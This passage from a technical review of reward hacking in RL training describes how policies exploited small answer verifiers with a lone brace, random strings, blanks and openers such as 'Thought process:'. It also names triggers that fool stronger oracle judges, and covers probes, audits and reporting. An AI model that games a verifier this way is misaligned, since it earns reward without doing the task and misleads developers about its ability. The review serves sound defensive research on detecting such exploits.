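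Fine-tuning made the 1.5-billion-parameter model better at judging ordinary answers but easier to fool. It accepted 11 of the 13 types of adversarial answer more often than before. The biggest increase was for imitations of a system message, from 1.7% to 32.5%. Acceptance fell for repeated words and halved for random characters. If Huang and colleagues used the same prompts here as in the accuracy test, the fine-tuned verifier had no instruction to reject nonsense, which may partly explain why it was easier to fool.

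Some of the differences between verifiers are hard to explain by their output format. The model general-verifier accepted 3.6% of the ready-made verdicts, even though several of them use the exact phrase in which it gives its own decision. R1-Distill-Verifier-1.5B, which gives its verdict as 1 or 0, accepted 16.1%.

The two xVerify models were far harder to fool than any other fine-tuned verifier. The 0.5-billion-parameter version accepted only 0.1% of trick answers on average, even less than the 3-billion version. Its precision and recall on ordinary answers were 0.79 and 0.62, so it was not rejecting nearly everything. Among the fine-tuned verifiers, accuracy on ordinary answers was a poor predictor of resistance to trick answers.

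Accuracy can be more informative for large judges that score free-form answers. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compared such judges on medical and scientific answers, which they scored against a list of criteria. On 2,000 fixed prompts, GPT-4o-mini agreed with a panel of stronger judges 76% to 82% of the time, and GPT-OSS-120B agreed 92% of the time. The policy later exploited GPT-4o-mini far more than GPT-OSS-120B. However, those judges differed mainly in overall quality, and free-form answers leave far more room for partial credit than short answers with a reference. An accuracy test can therefore rule out a poor judge, but it cannot show that an accurate one will resist exploitation.

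The probe's percentages have several limitations. With 471 fake answers of each type, one acceptance changes the rate by 0.2 points, and a verifier that accepts none could still have a true acceptance rate of up to about 0.6% (the usual 95% bound of three divided by the number of trials). Accepting an approving word is not necessarily an error, since "yes" is the correct answer to some questions. The average also weights every type equally, although a policy needs only one type that fools the verifier and that it can find by chance.

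*Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) also proposes an audit to detect a dangerous verifier before a policy learns from it. Its experiments use a synthetic setting, so they support the idea of an audit more than they support any particular test for mathematics verifiers.

### Blanks, punctuation and opening phrases

Zhao and colleagues used a narrower set of fake answers on many more questions. They gave each judge ten responses: a blank space, a full stop, a comma, a colon, the phrases "Thought process:" and "Let's solve this problem step by step.", and the word "Solution" in English, Chinese, Japanese and Spanish. The phrases came from a training run in which the policy ended up writing little else. None of the ten contains an instruction to the judge or a claim to be correct.

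The questions came from the test sets of five datasets. Multi-subject RLVR and NaturalReasoning cover general knowledge and reasoning, GSM8K covers grade-school arithmetic, MATH covers competition mathematics, and the fifth contains 933 problems from AIME, a hard American math competition. There were about 18,000 questions in all, and each judge gave more than 180,000 verdicts. The fine-tuned verifiers received their own standard prompts.

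The table gives the average false positive percentage over the ten responses, then the percentage for the worst response. Omni-Judge, a 2024 verifier for mathematics, restates the final answer, gives its verdict and then justifies it.

| Dataset | general-verifier | Omni-Judge | Multi-sub RM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-subject RLVR | 4.6 (worst 26.7) | 19.6 (worst 54.1) | 0.1 (worst 0.5) |
| NaturalReasoning | 6.1 (worst 28.6) | 16.1 (worst 37.6) | 5.2 (worst 11.5) |
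| GSM8K | 9.4 (worst 53.4) | 8.5 (worst 24.9) | 0.0 (worst 0.0) |
| MATH | 13.8 (worst 66.8) | 23.4 (worst 49.4) | 0.1 (worst 0.3) |
| AIME | 14.7 (worst 87.0) | 3.7 (worst 13.9) | 0.0 (worst 0.0) |
| **All five** | **9.7 (worst 87.0)** | **14.3 (worst 54.1)** | **1.1 (worst 11.5)** |

Two triggers fool general-verifier much more often than its averages suggest. It accepted a blank on 66.8% of the MATH questions and "Thought process:" on 87.0% of the AIME questions, and these two triggers account for about nine tenths of its false positives on both datasets. It almost never accepted the word "Solution" in any language, and it accepted a full stop on at most 1.3% of questions in any dataset. General-verifier looks more dangerous for training than Omni-Judge, despite its better overall rate of 9.7%, because a policy that found either trigger would collect a reward on most of the hard questions.

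Omni-Judge's errors were spread more widely. On MATH it accepted a blank 49.4% of the time, a colon 43.4%, "Thought process:" 38.6% and a comma 33.5%, even though its prompt calls for the answer inside the box and these responses contain no box.

Multi-sub RM had almost no false positives on mathematics. It did worst on NaturalReasoning, where it accepted a blank answer 11.5% of the time and a colon or "Thought process:" about 11% of the time. A test on mathematics alone would have missed this, so the probe questions should cover every subject in the training set.

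Fine-tuning can also make a verifier harder to fool. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct accepted 12.6% of the fake responses, while Multi-sub RM, which was fine-tuned from it, accepted 1.1%. For Huang and colleagues' verifier, however, fine-tuning raised the rate from 12.3% to 18.8%. The two pairs of models differ in training data, size and prompt, so we cannot tell from this comparison which of these caused the opposite results.

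The two probe studies agree reasonably well on general-verifier where they overlap. Huang and colleagues found that it accepted 5.9% of single symbols, and Zhao and colleagues found that it accepted between 1.3% and 8.3% of punctuation marks on MATH. The blank accounts for the difference between their results. Whether a policy could exploit the blank depends on the pipeline, because many extraction programs reject an empty box before it reaches the verifier. A policy can write "Thought process:" inside the box, but Zhao and colleagues tested that phrase only as the whole response.

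A fixed list of triggers will always be incomplete, but it can be extended by searching for similar text. Zhao and colleagues collected about 1.5 million short sentences and words from an encyclopedia, a dictionary and collections of worked solutions. They used a small text-embedding model, which places texts of similar meaning close together, to find the five nearest neighbours of each of three known triggers. They picked two of each five at random and tried them on GPT-4o. All six fooled it on some questions. The most effective, "Let's do this step by step.", fooled it on 50.0% of GSM8K questions. A developer could run the same search against a small verifier for very little money.

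GPT-4o, which supplied training labels for R1-Distill-Verifier-1.5B and xVerify, accepted the ten original responses 14.6% of the time on average and 53.6% in the worst case. Its labels for ordinary answers are good, and its agreement with human judges in Zhao and colleagues' test was 0.90. But anyone who adds empty answers to a training or test set should label them as wrong by rule, not with a language model.

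### The effect of model size

The two studies seem to disagree about the effect of model size. Huang and colleagues found that larger untuned models were mostly harder to fool. The average rate at which the Qwen2.5 instruction models were fooled fell from 6.2% at 1.5 billion parameters to 1.2% at 72 billion. For the models distilled from DeepSeek-R1, it fell from 12.3% at 1.5 billion to 1.8% at 32 billion. Models specialised in mathematics were fooled much more often at every size, with rates of 23.7% at 1.5 billion and 12.0% at 72 billion.

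Larger models still had isolated weaknesses. The 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model accepted 16.6% of the answers with an invented justification, while the 14-billion and 72-billion versions accepted none. The 72-billion version accepted 10.0% of the imitation system messages.

Zhao and colleagues found that false positives in the Qwen2.5 family rose sharply at 1.5 to 3 billion parameters, fell at 7 to 14 billion and climbed again at 32 and 72 billion. The 72-billion model accepted 66.8% of the fake responses, compared with 12.6% for the 7-billion one. The 0.5-billion model had the fewest false positives, but its agreement with GPT-4o was only 0.10, so it was of no use as a judge. Many compact verifiers are built from models of 1.5 to 3 billion parameters, a size that was unusually easy to fool in this family.

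Their tentative explanation is that models of different sizes check answers differently. The smallest compares surface text and rejects anything that looks different. Models of 1.5 to 3 billion parameters notice loose similarities but cannot check them, so they accept too much. Those of 7 to 14 billion can compare the response with the reference. The largest tend to solve the problem themselves and compare their own solution with the reference, so they approve the response without really judging it. Zhao and colleagues had noticed that Claude 4 Sonnet occasionally did this.

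If that is right, the studies may disagree because they used different prompts. Huang and colleagues left out the question when they tested the accuracy of untuned models. If they also left it out of their probe, a large model would have had no problem to solve. But they describe pairing each fake answer with the original problem, so this explanation is a guess.

### The effect of removing the question

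Zhao and colleagues tested the idea by deleting the question from the prompt, so the judge saw only the response and the reference answer. For Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, the average false positive rate fell from 87.6% to 0.0% on GSM8K, from 78.7% to 2.8% on MATH and from 54.0% to 0.0% on AIME. For the 7-billion-parameter model, it fell from 12.8% to 0.7% on GSM8K, from 22.1% to 6.1% on MATH and from 3.9% to 0.0% on AIME.

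So including the question in a verifier's input can weaken the verifier, even though the policy has no control over the question. The verifier may solve the problem itself, find that its solution matches the reference, and accept a response that contains no answer. For mathematics, Zhao and colleagues recommend leaving the question out, but there are three reasons for caution.

Removing the question did not eliminate every trigger. The 7-billion-parameter model still accepted the word "Solution" on 22.2% of MATH questions. On NaturalReasoning, the 72-billion-parameter model's rate fell only from 62.3% to 50.1%.

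Zhao and colleagues measured only false positives in this experiment. A verifier that doesn't see the question would probably reject more correct answers that make sense only in light of the question. A developer should therefore measure recall with and without the question on the answers that the rules reject.

Finally, neither model in the experiment was fine-tuned. The four compact verifiers compared earlier were all trained with the question included, so removing it would give them an unfamiliar input. Fine-tuning a new verifier for mathematics without the question from the start would be a cleaner test than any in the studies discussed here.

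### The effect of reasoning and voting

The low rates of the two xVerify models fit Huang and colleagues' preference for verdict-only verifiers, but Zhao and colleagues' results show that a verdict-only output is not enough. They told their general-purpose judges to answer only YES or NO, and to answer NO if the solution was unclear or incomplete. Llama 3 8B still accepted 76.9% of the fake responses, and Llama 3 70B accepted 80.6%. The xVerify models and Multi-sub RM were all fine-tuned on large and varied sets of labelled answers to output a bare verdict. The instruction to reject incomplete solutions is worth including, but these results give little reason to rely on it.

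Zhao and colleagues also rewrote the prompt to make the judge reason step by step before its verdict, sampled five verdicts for each response and took the majority. The overall false positive rate of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct rose from 12.6% to 40.4%. Most of the increase came from GSM8K, where the rate rose from 12.8% to 87.6%, and MATH, where it rose from 22.1% to 51.6%. On AIME it rose only from 3.9% to 4.2%.

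This pattern fits the idea that a judge solves the problem itself. A 7-billion-parameter model that reasons step by step can solve most grade-school problems, some MATH problems and few AIME problems, and its false positives are likewise most common on grade-school problems and least common on AIME. Zhao and colleagues propose this explanation only for the largest models, so extending it to this one is speculative.

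Reasoning affected other judges differently. The overall rate for Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct fell from 66.8% to 50.9%, although its rate on GSM8K rose to 95.5%. Llama 3 8B improved on every dataset, and its rate on AIME dropped from 82.0% to about 8%. Whether reasoning makes a verifier safer depends on the verifier, so a developer has to test each one with and without it.

The experiment changed the reasoning and the voting together, so it cannot show how much each contributed. Voting alone has a predictable effect, however. Suppose a verifier accepts a given trigger on a given question with probability q each time it samples a verdict. The majority of five independent verdicts accepts it with probability

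$$10q^3(1-q)^2 + 5q^4(1-q) + q^5$$

Suppose a verifier accepts a particular wrong answer with probability q each time it is run. A majority vote over five independent runs accepts that answer 16% of the time if q is 0.3, and 84% of the time if q is 0.7. Voting therefore reduces occasional mistakes, but if a trigger fools the verifier more than half the time, answers containing it would be rewarded even more often than before. Voting also takes five times as much computation.

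## Auditing the verifier while the policy trains

Accuracy tests and probes use answers that the policy in training did not write, and the mix of wrong answers changes as the policy learns. A developer therefore has to keep checking the verifier's verdicts on the policy's latest answers. Developers usually do this by scoring the same policy with a stronger judge whose verdicts are never used in the reward. The average of those scores is called the oracle reward, and divergence is the point at which the training reward starts rising faster than the oracle reward.

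### The oracle reward

The procedure has four steps.

1. Save a checkpoint (a copy of the policy) at regular intervals.
2. Sample questions at random from the training set and have the checkpoint answer them with the prompt and settings used in training.
3. Score each response twice, once with the training verifier and once with the stronger judge.
4. Subtract the average oracle reward from the average training reward.

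Huang and colleagues sampled 1,000 training questions at each checkpoint and used GPT-4o as the judge, giving it the extracted answer rather than the whole response. GPT-4o's agreement with the two human annotators mentioned earlier, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.93 overall and ranged from 0.91 on general science to 0.96 on DeepScaleR. If half the answers were correct, a kappa of 0.93 would mean disagreement on about 3.5% of all answers.

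The gap between the two rewards is a difference between two kinds of disagreement:

$$g = a - b$$

Here a is the share of responses that the verifier accepts and the oracle rejects, and b is the share that the verifier rejects and the oracle accepts. A verifier that wrongly accepts 3% of responses and wrongly rejects another 3% has a gap of zero. Ordinary false negatives can therefore offset early exploitation in the gap, so it is better to record a and b separately than only the gap.

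Huang and colleagues describe the oracle reward as "combining with GPT-4o", which probably means that GPT-4o replaced the model verifier while the rule-based check stayed in place. If so, a wrong answer that the rules accept raises both rewards equally, and the audit misses it. This hardly matters for short mathematics answers, but Math-Verify is less reliable when it accepts matrices or piecewise functions, so the oracle should also judge the answers of those types that it accepts.

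### How many responses to audit

If the audit finds no false positives among 1,000 responses, the true share may still be as high as about 0.3%, by the same 95% bound as for the probes. In a run with 8,192 responses per step, that would be about 25 wrongly rewarded responses each step. A clean audit of this size therefore shows that the policy is not using a trigger often, but the policy may already have found one.

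If the verifier and the oracle score the same n responses, the standard error of the gap is

$$\sqrt{\frac{a + b - g^2}{n}}$$

The table applies this to 1,000 responses.

| Gap | Accepted by the verifier only | Accepted by the oracle only | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 200 | 0 | 0.013 |
| 0.2 | 230 | 30 | 0.015 |
| 0.004 | 4 | 0 | 0.002 |
| 0.004 | 30 | 26 | 0.007 |

In an audit of 1,000 responses, a gap of 0.2, roughly the size that Huang and colleagues saw in a run on general science questions, is at least 13 standard errors from zero. An audit of 100 responses would also detect it. A gap of 0.004, just above the largest in their run with xVerify-3B-Ia (where the gap stayed between 0.0011 and 0.0036), is at most two standard errors from zero and possibly only half of one. It is also much smaller than the rate at which GPT-4o and the human annotators disagreed, so it supports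 "no visible exploitation" but gives little information about the verifier's exact false positive rate. With ordinary disagreements of about 3% in each direction, an audit of 1,000 responses can reliably detect a gap of about 0.025.

The formula fails if the two rewards come from different responses, as when a developer takes the training reward from the log and scores a fresh sample with the oracle. With about half the answers correct, the standard error of the gap is then about 0.017, so a gap of 0.004 is indistinguishable from noise.

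Several responses to the same question also give less information than the same number of responses to different questions. Huang and colleagues seem to have sampled several per question, since an average such as 0.4315 cannot come from 1,000 scores of 0 or 1. Gupta and Joshi cite an intraclass correlation of 0.53 for rule-based checkers' errors across eight responses to one question, where 0 would mean that the errors are unrelated and 1 that they always occur together. They note that the question's shared difficulty may explain part of the correlation. If a model verifier's errors were equally correlated, eight responses to each of 1,000 questions would give about as much information as 1,700 independent responses. One response to each of 8,000 questions would give more information from the same number of responses.

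In a hybrid verifier, the most informative responses to audit are the ones that the rules rejected and the model accepted, because they include all of the model's false positives. If 90% of these answers are correct early in the run and 80% are correct later, two samples of 300, one early and one late, are enough to detect the drop, which is about three and a half standard errors.

*Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a study of models that answer questions about images, compares the trained model's outputs with those of the model before reinforcement learning and keeps only the cases where the reward went up. It then measures the share of these cases that a 235-billion-parameter judge classifies as hacking. If that share is higher than the share among all outputs, the gains in reward come disproportionately from hacking. The same comparison would work for answer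 verifiers, with the starting policy's answers to the audit questions as the baseline.

### When the oracle accepts the same nonsense

GPT-4o's agreement with people does not cover the answers that a policy writes once it has found a trigger. In the probe by Zhao and colleagues, its worst result was on GSM8K, where it accepted the response "Let's solve this problem step by step." 53.6% of the time. It also accepted the word "Solution" 40.1% of the time and a blank 35.9% of the time. On the much harder AIME problems, the three rates were 15.3%, 10.2% and 3.9%.

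A policy that writes only the first of these openers on grade-school problems has a true accuracy of zero, but at these rates its oracle reward would be 0.54, which could be mistaken for the reward of a mediocre policy. If the training verifier accepted 90% of the responses, an audit would still detect the gap of 0.36. Exploitation is harder to detect when it begins. If 5% of responses consist of the opener and the verifier accepts them all, they inflate the training reward by 0.05, but the gap is only about 0.023, just under what an audit of 1,000 responses can reliably detect.

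Zhao and colleagues gave GPT-4o whole responses and a different prompt, so its rates may have been lower in Huang and colleagues' audit. The oracle needs its own probe, with the audit's exact prompt and input. As with training labels, a simple rule should mark blanks, lone symbols and known openers as wrong before they reach the oracle.

Adding more judges may help less than expected. Gupta and Joshi describe a study in which the errors of nine leading models were so correlated that the panel was worth about two independent votes. They also describe a study of reward models for open-ended tasks, in which the policy's outputs eventually fooled the stronger judge too and reached an 89.6% win rate on a creative-writing benchmark. Reference answers make judges harder to fool, but an oracle reward that rises with the training reward does not prove real progress. A person should therefore read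 some of the answers that both judges accepted, as well as those they disagreed on.

### How often to audit, and which checkpoint to report

The policy can collapse quickly. *AdvJudge-Zero* (Li, Wu and Liu, 2025) describes policies trained with GRPO against a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 judge. In one run, the policy's answers were coherent until step 149 and had shrunk to empty strings by step 170. Huang and colleagues list most of the checkpoints in their xVerify run at intervals of 50 steps, so a collapse this fast could happen between two of them.

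Auditing every ten steps is affordable. At the GPT-4o prices used in the earlier cost estimate, an audit of 1,000 verdicts costs $2 to $3.50, so 50 audits over a 500-step run would cost $100 to $175, a tiny fraction of the cost of scoring every training response.

A run's best accuracy can hide later exploitation of the verifier. Huang and colleagues' main accuracy table lists the best checkpoint of each run, where the policy trained with R1-Distill-Verifier-1.5B averaged 55.6 over six benchmarks, compared with 55.0 for the rules alone. They mark the run as hacked because the training reward diverged from the oracle reward at around step 450, and the oracle reward and accuracy collapsed towards the end. A developer who picked the checkpoint with the highest training reward could get a much less accurate model, because after divergence that reward is highest when the policy is exploiting the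 verifier most.

### Signals that cost almost nothing

A developer can record some warning signs at every step without a stronger judge. The clearest example comes from the training run that led Zhao and colleagues to study triggers, in which response length dropped sharply to fewer than 30 tokens. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on 30,000 questions using REINFORCE, a simpler algorithm than GRPO, with four responses per question and the much larger Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct as the verifier.

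At the same time, the KL divergence surged, which means the policy's next-word probabilities moved sharply away from those of a reference model, usually the policy before training. The small penalty on KL divergence in Zhao and colleagues' training objective didn't prevent this.

After training, the policy answered 94.26% of 5,000 new questions with only "Thought Process:". Thirteen such openers made up 99.2% of its responses, and the 72-billion-parameter judge accepted about 90% of all responses. Any of the signals below would have exposed this run, but each misses some other kind of exploitation.

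Monitoring for sudden drops in response length catches blanks and openers. According to Gupta and Joshi, 88% of the false positives in Li and colleagues' *AdvJudge-Zero* runs were empty outputs. Response length is less useful if the verifier reads only the extracted answer, since the policy can write a page of normal working and then put a bracket in the box. In that case, it is better to compare the length of the extracted answer with that of the reference. The audit should track the distribution of this measure and not only its average, because the policy in Huang and colleagues' run used both single characters and long meaningless strings, which together can produce an unremarkable average.

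KL divergence from the starting model can help detect an exploit whatever its trigger looks like, but only an abrupt change is informative because the divergence also rises in healthy training. Huang and colleagues set the KL penalty to zero, so a developer using a similar set-up would have to keep a copy of the starting model and compute the divergence just for monitoring.

A program can count, with almost no compute, how often each answer string earns a reward across questions with different reference answers. Such questions should rarely share a rewarded answer, so an exploit such as a lone bracket would top the list within a few steps. The count would miss random strings, because each one is different.

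In a hybrid verifier, developers can also track the share of rule-rejected answers that the model accepts, which will rise if the policy finds a trigger. Huang and colleagues' accuracy figures imply that the untuned 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model accepted about one in twenty of the answers that reached it on DeepScaleR. The normal share varies with the policy and the dataset, so a developer should measure it in the first steps of the run and watch for a rise. A rise can also have a harmless cause, such as the policy starting to write correct answers in a format that the rules cannot parse.

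It is also useful to log the share of responses where the pipeline can't extract an answer or the verifier returns no readable verdict. Long meaningless text can derail a verifier that writes out its reasoning, and these failures may start to appear before the policy finds a string that gets wrong answers accepted.

These numbers don't replace reading the answers. If a tenth of the answers that only the model verifier accepted are fake, a random sample of 20 has an 88% chance of including at least one fake. A generative verifier's reasoning is also worth reading. In one of Huang and colleagues' examples, the reference answer was 0.3 and the policy had submitted a single bracket. The verifier described the submission as a set containing 0.3 and concluded that the two were equivalent. In another, the verifier copied out a long random string and then declared it equivalent to 2039191 without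 comparing the two.

Looking at many responses side by side probably helps. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which a language model looked for reward hacking by coding agents. Its score rose from 0.45 to 0.63 (on a scale from 0 to 1) when it compared ten attempts. In another study, on rubric-based rewards, an auditing agent flagged all six hacked runs. Neither experiment involved a small answer verifier.

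### What to report about a run

Gupta and Joshi propose a reporting protocol based on problems they found across their 58 studies. The table gives the parts that apply to verifiers with a reference answer.

| Subject | What to report |
|---|---|
| Verifier | Its name and version, the answer-extraction settings and how many responses they cover, the limit on its output, and the separate grader for the final evaluation |
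| Verifier's errors | False positive and false negative rates on the policy's own outputs at the start and end of training, whether the errors are random or systematic, probe results, and the share of invalid responses |
| Training | Oracle reward beside training reward, the final and best checkpoints, several random seeds or a measure of variance, and accuracy over several attempts as well as one |
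| Evaluation | More than one family of models, baselines with random and format-only rewards, benchmarks newer than the model, a test for memorised questions, and results by problem and category |
| Data | Checks of the reference answers, and the released verdicts and code |

According to the protocol, entropy (a measure of how varied the policy's word choices are) is also not a reliable sign of a healthy run.

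The random-reward baseline matters because benchmark accuracy can rise without a working verifier. In one study that Gupta and Joshi review, training Qwen2.5-Math-7B with random rewards raised its MATH-500 accuracy by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. The gains largely vanished on the newer AIME 2025. Researchers still dispute the cause, but one possible explanation is that the model had memorised test questions. Benchmark scores from such a model are therefore a poor substitute for an oracle reward.

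Testing a verifier with several seeds matters because it can look safe in one run and fail in the next. In Li and colleagues' *AdvJudge-Zero* runs, a 30-billion-parameter judge led to collapse in five of ten runs on MATH and three of ten on GSM8K, with only the random seed changing. A single run on MATH would have had about a 50% chance of showing no collapse. Even ten runs without a collapse would be consistent with a true collapse rate of up to 26%, since a 26% rate would still produce that result 5% of the time.

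## What happened when policies trained against small verifiers

Most of the direct evidence on small answer verifiers comes from one set of experiments. Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls of Rule- and Model-based Verifiers*, the first version of *From Accuracy to Robustness*, trained the same policy several times and changed only the verifier. The policy learned to exploit R1-Distill-Verifier-1.5B, which they had fine-tuned themselves, on all three question sets. On DeepScaleR, the main set, general-verifier, xVerify-3B-Ia and the untuned base model of R1-Distill-Verifier-1.5B all lasted to the end of their runs.

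### The set-up

The policy was the base version of Qwen2.5-7B, a 2024 model that continues text but has not been trained to follow instructions. Huang and colleagues applied GRPO to it without first training it on worked examples.

Two settings let the policy move far from where it started. The researchers set the KL penalty to zero, and they limited each update unevenly. GRPO compares a token's new probability with its old one, and here it stopped pushing the probability up after a 28% rise and down after a 20% fall. Rare tokens therefore had more room to become common than common tokens had to become rare. Both settings follow a published recipe, *DAPO* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025).

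Every model verifier worked second in a hybrid, after Math-Verify. One further run used Math-Verify alone, for comparison.

### When the rewards came apart

With R1-Distill-Verifier-1.5B as the verifier on DeepScaleR, the training reward tracked the oracle reward for about 450 steps, then surged while the oracle reward did not. Accuracy on the test benchmarks fell, and training collapsed. On the other two question sets, the two rewards diverged earlier.

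| Question set | Recall of Math-Verify alone | Step at which the rewards diverged | Responses scored by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepScaleR | 0.94 | About 450 | 3.7 million |
| Skywork-OR1 | 0.88 | About 400 | 3.3 million |
| WebInstruct-Verified | 0.47 | About 200 | 1.6 million |

The last column assumes 8,192 responses per step on all three sets. On WebInstruct-Verified, the gap between the rewards reached about 0.2, so the verifier wrongly rewarded at least one response in five.

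The exploit appeared earlier on question sets where the rules missed more correct answers. But three sets are too few to establish a pattern, and they also differ in difficulty and subject.

A trial run of 100 or 150 steps would have missed the exploit on every one of these sets, and on DeepScaleR even a 400-step run would have shown no problem. Anyone who tests a new verifier with a short run before scaling up could therefore miss an exploit like this.

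Exploits in different set-ups also took up to a few hundred steps to appear. Gupta and Joshi describe *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (Helff and colleagues, 2026), in which a rule-based checker for logic puzzles checked only the labels a policy predicted, not the rule it was supposed to infer. The reward began to diverge from true performance at about step 250. In another study in the survey, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) planted eight biases in judges that scored free-form answers against a list of criteria. Policies exploited six of the biases, after 68 to 478 steps, but not the other two. Step counts are a crude measure because a step can contain a few dozen responses or several thousand. Still, 100 steps without an exploit is only weak evidence that a verifier is robust.

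### The brace and the random string

The policy found two triggers, a single symbol and a long meaningless string, which fooled the verifier in different ways. Huang and colleagues published an example of each, with the verifier's reasoning.

In the example with the brace, the question asks for the sum 1/10 + 2/20 + 3/30, and the reference answer is 0.3. The policy submitted only "{". The rules could not match this to 0.3, so the answer went to R1-Distill-Verifier-1.5B, whose prompt listed the question, the reference answer and the policy's answer one after another. The verifier then reasoned in four steps.

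1. It restated the two answers and described the policy's as a set containing one element, 0.3. The policy had written no number, so the verifier must have supplied it, presumably from the reference a line or two above.
2. It claimed that a set with one element is equivalent to the element itself, and gave {5} and 5 as an example. This is false in mathematics, although a lenient marker might overlook stray braces around a correct number.
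3. It considered whether any special definition would change the result and decided that none would.
4. It declared itself confident and accepted the answer.

The decisive mistake is in the first step, and every later step relies on the invented 0.3. The extra reasoning therefore made the verdict look better supported without giving the verifier another chance to notice that the answer was empty.

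The policy could almost certainly have added these three simple fractions without the trick, since Qwen2.5-7B already answered 88.2% of GSM8K problems correctly before any reinforcement learning. But the brace and the correct answer receive the same reward of 1. If all eight responses to an easy question receive 1, whether they solve the problem or use the brace, every advantage is zero and the update does not favour the responses that solve it. A policy that learns to use the brace on hard questions can therefore start using it on easy ones without losing any reward, and its accuracy then falls on problems it used to solve.

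The example with the random string comes from a much harder question. The question defines a function by an equation that holds for all real numbers, and asks how many values the sum of the function over the integers from −2019 to 2019 can take. The reference answer is 2039191. The policy submitted roughly 200 random letters, digits and punctuation marks. The verifier's output quoted the whole string, then stated that the two answers were mathematically equivalent.

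There is no argument between the quotation and the verdict, although the prompt called for a step-by-step explanation. The verifier misread the answer with the brace and reasoned from that misreading, but it seems to have lost track of the task altogether when given the random string. These are probably two separate weaknesses, so fixing one may not fix the other.

The policy's string was also much shorter than the 1,000 random characters the researchers later used in their probe, so the probe tested a similar trigger rather than the exact one the policy had found.

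### The runs that held

The most informative of the successful runs used DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B as the verifier, the model that Huang and colleagues fine-tuned to make R1-Distill-Verifier-1.5B. The two verifiers have the same size and architecture, and they scored the same policy on the same questions, but the policy learned to exploit only the fine-tuned one. Fine-tuning had improved that verifier's accuracy on ordinary answers, so the researchers expected it to train a better policy.

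A normal accuracy test of the complete hybrid would not have revealed the difference. On DeepScaleR, the hybrid had a precision of 0.986 and a recall of 0.968 with the untuned model, and 0.983 and 0.973 with the fine-tuned model. A developer would reasonably have considered the two equal, or preferred the fine-tuned version for its higher recall.

The policy also did not exploit General-verifier on DeepScaleR, even though the verifier accepted more than a quarter of the fake answers that included an invented justification in the probe. The policy evidently did not converge on writing that kind of answer.

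For xVerify-3B-Ia, the researchers published rewards at individual checkpoints with scores on AIME 2024, a set of 30 competition problems. The policy attempted each problem 32 times, and the researchers averaged the results.

| Step | Training reward | Oracle reward | AIME 2024 accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.4326 | 0.4315 | 6.9 |
| 250 | 0.5083 | 0.5047 | 15.2 |
| 300 | 0.5233 | 0.5203 | 18.6 |
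| 350 | 0.5338 | 0.5303 | 17.2 |
| 400 | 0.5551 | 0.5516 | 16.2 |
| 450 | 0.5244 | 0.5232 | 19.3 |
| 550 | 0.5555 | 0.5527 | 21.7 |

The training reward is slightly above the oracle reward at all seven checkpoints. If the differences were noise, they would all have the same sign about once in 64 tries, so xVerify probably accepted a few more answers than GPT-4o would have. But the excess did not grow, as it would have if the policy had been learning a trigger. It was 0.0036 at step 250 and 0.0029 at step 550.

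Both rewards dropped by about 0.03 between steps 400 and 450 and then recovered. Since they dropped together, the cause was probably the policy or the mix of questions, not the verifier. A developer watching only the training reward could not tell this kind of drop from the start of a more serious problem.

The starting model scored 0.3 on AIME, and the score rose from 6.9 to 21.7 over the run. This is good evidence that the policy was learning mathematics, because the benchmark does not depend on xVerify. Small differences between checkpoints mean little, because one problem is worth 3.3 points. The dip from 18.6 to 16.2 could come from a single problem that the policy had stopped solving.

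These results would be more reassuring if the runs had been longer. The last xVerify checkpoint is at step 550, only 100 steps after R1-Distill-Verifier-1.5B failed on the same questions. Of the three question sets, DeepScaleR is also the one where that exploit took longest to appear, so it is the least demanding test. Huang and colleagues report one run for each verifier. Given how much the random seed mattered in Li and colleagues' *AdvJudge-Zero* experiments, a verifier that wasn't exploited in one run might be exploited in another.

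### How much the verifier changed the final scores

The researchers scored each run's best checkpoint on six mathematics benchmarks: GSM8K, MATH-500, Minerva Math, OlympiadBench, AIME 2024 and AMC 2023. The two versions of the paper give different scores. The earlier one also includes a second set in which GPT-4o marked the answers, because the usual marking program is itself rule-based.

| Verifier used in training | Average, earlier version | The same, marked by GPT-4o | Average, later version | Outcome on DeepScaleR |
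|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (the starting model) | 39.8 | 42.6 | | |
| Math-Verify alone | 55.1 | 58.4 | 55.0 | Held |
| With the untuned 1.5B model | 58.3 | 60.4 | 57.3 | Held |
| With general-verifier | 57.8 | 60.0 | 57.0 | Held |
| With R1-Distill-Verifier-1.5B | 58.1 | 59.9 | 55.6 | Diverged near step 450 |

Most of the improvement came from reinforcement learning itself. Every verifier raised the average score by at least 15 points, and the choice of verifier changed it by about three more. Huang and colleagues compare the rules-only run with SimpleRL-Zoo, an earlier model trained from the same starting point on easier data and a tenth as much of it. The rules-only run scored 0.6 points above SimpleRL-Zoo's 54.5, while adding a model verifier raised the score by about three points.

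The exploited run looks fine in this table, probably because its best checkpoint predates the collapse. In the earlier version, it averaged 58.1, 0.2 points below the best score. It led the rules-only run by 3.0 points, but 2.5 of those came from AMC 2023, where it scored 77.5 against 62.5, a difference of six problems out of 40. Without AMC 2023, the averages in the earlier version are 53.6 for the rules-only run, 54.2 for the exploited run, 55.4 for general-verifier and 56.0 for the untuned model.

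A policy that solves 70% of the problems on a 40-problem benchmark has a standard error of about seven points, which amounts to more than one point on the average of six benchmarks. This sampling error may explain some of the change between versions, where the exploited run lost 2.5 points and the rules-only run lost 0.1. A lead of two or three points from one run is encouraging but not conclusive.

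The scores also depend on which marker is used. On Minerva Math, the rule-based marker gave the rules-only policy 37.5 and the hybrid policy, trained with the untuned model, 41.2. GPT-4o reversed the order, giving them 53.3 and 50.0. Averaged over the six benchmarks, the hybrid policy's lead shrinks from 3.2 points to 2.0 when GPT-4o does the marking.

Scores varied more between runs on the other two question sets. The best checkpoints trained on Skywork-OR1 averaged between 55.5 and 60.6, and those trained on WebInstruct-Verified scored between 35.9 and 45.0 on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. One would expect verifiers to matter more on these sets, since the rules reject more correct answers and the exploit appears sooner.

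### A frozen verifier against one that keeps learning

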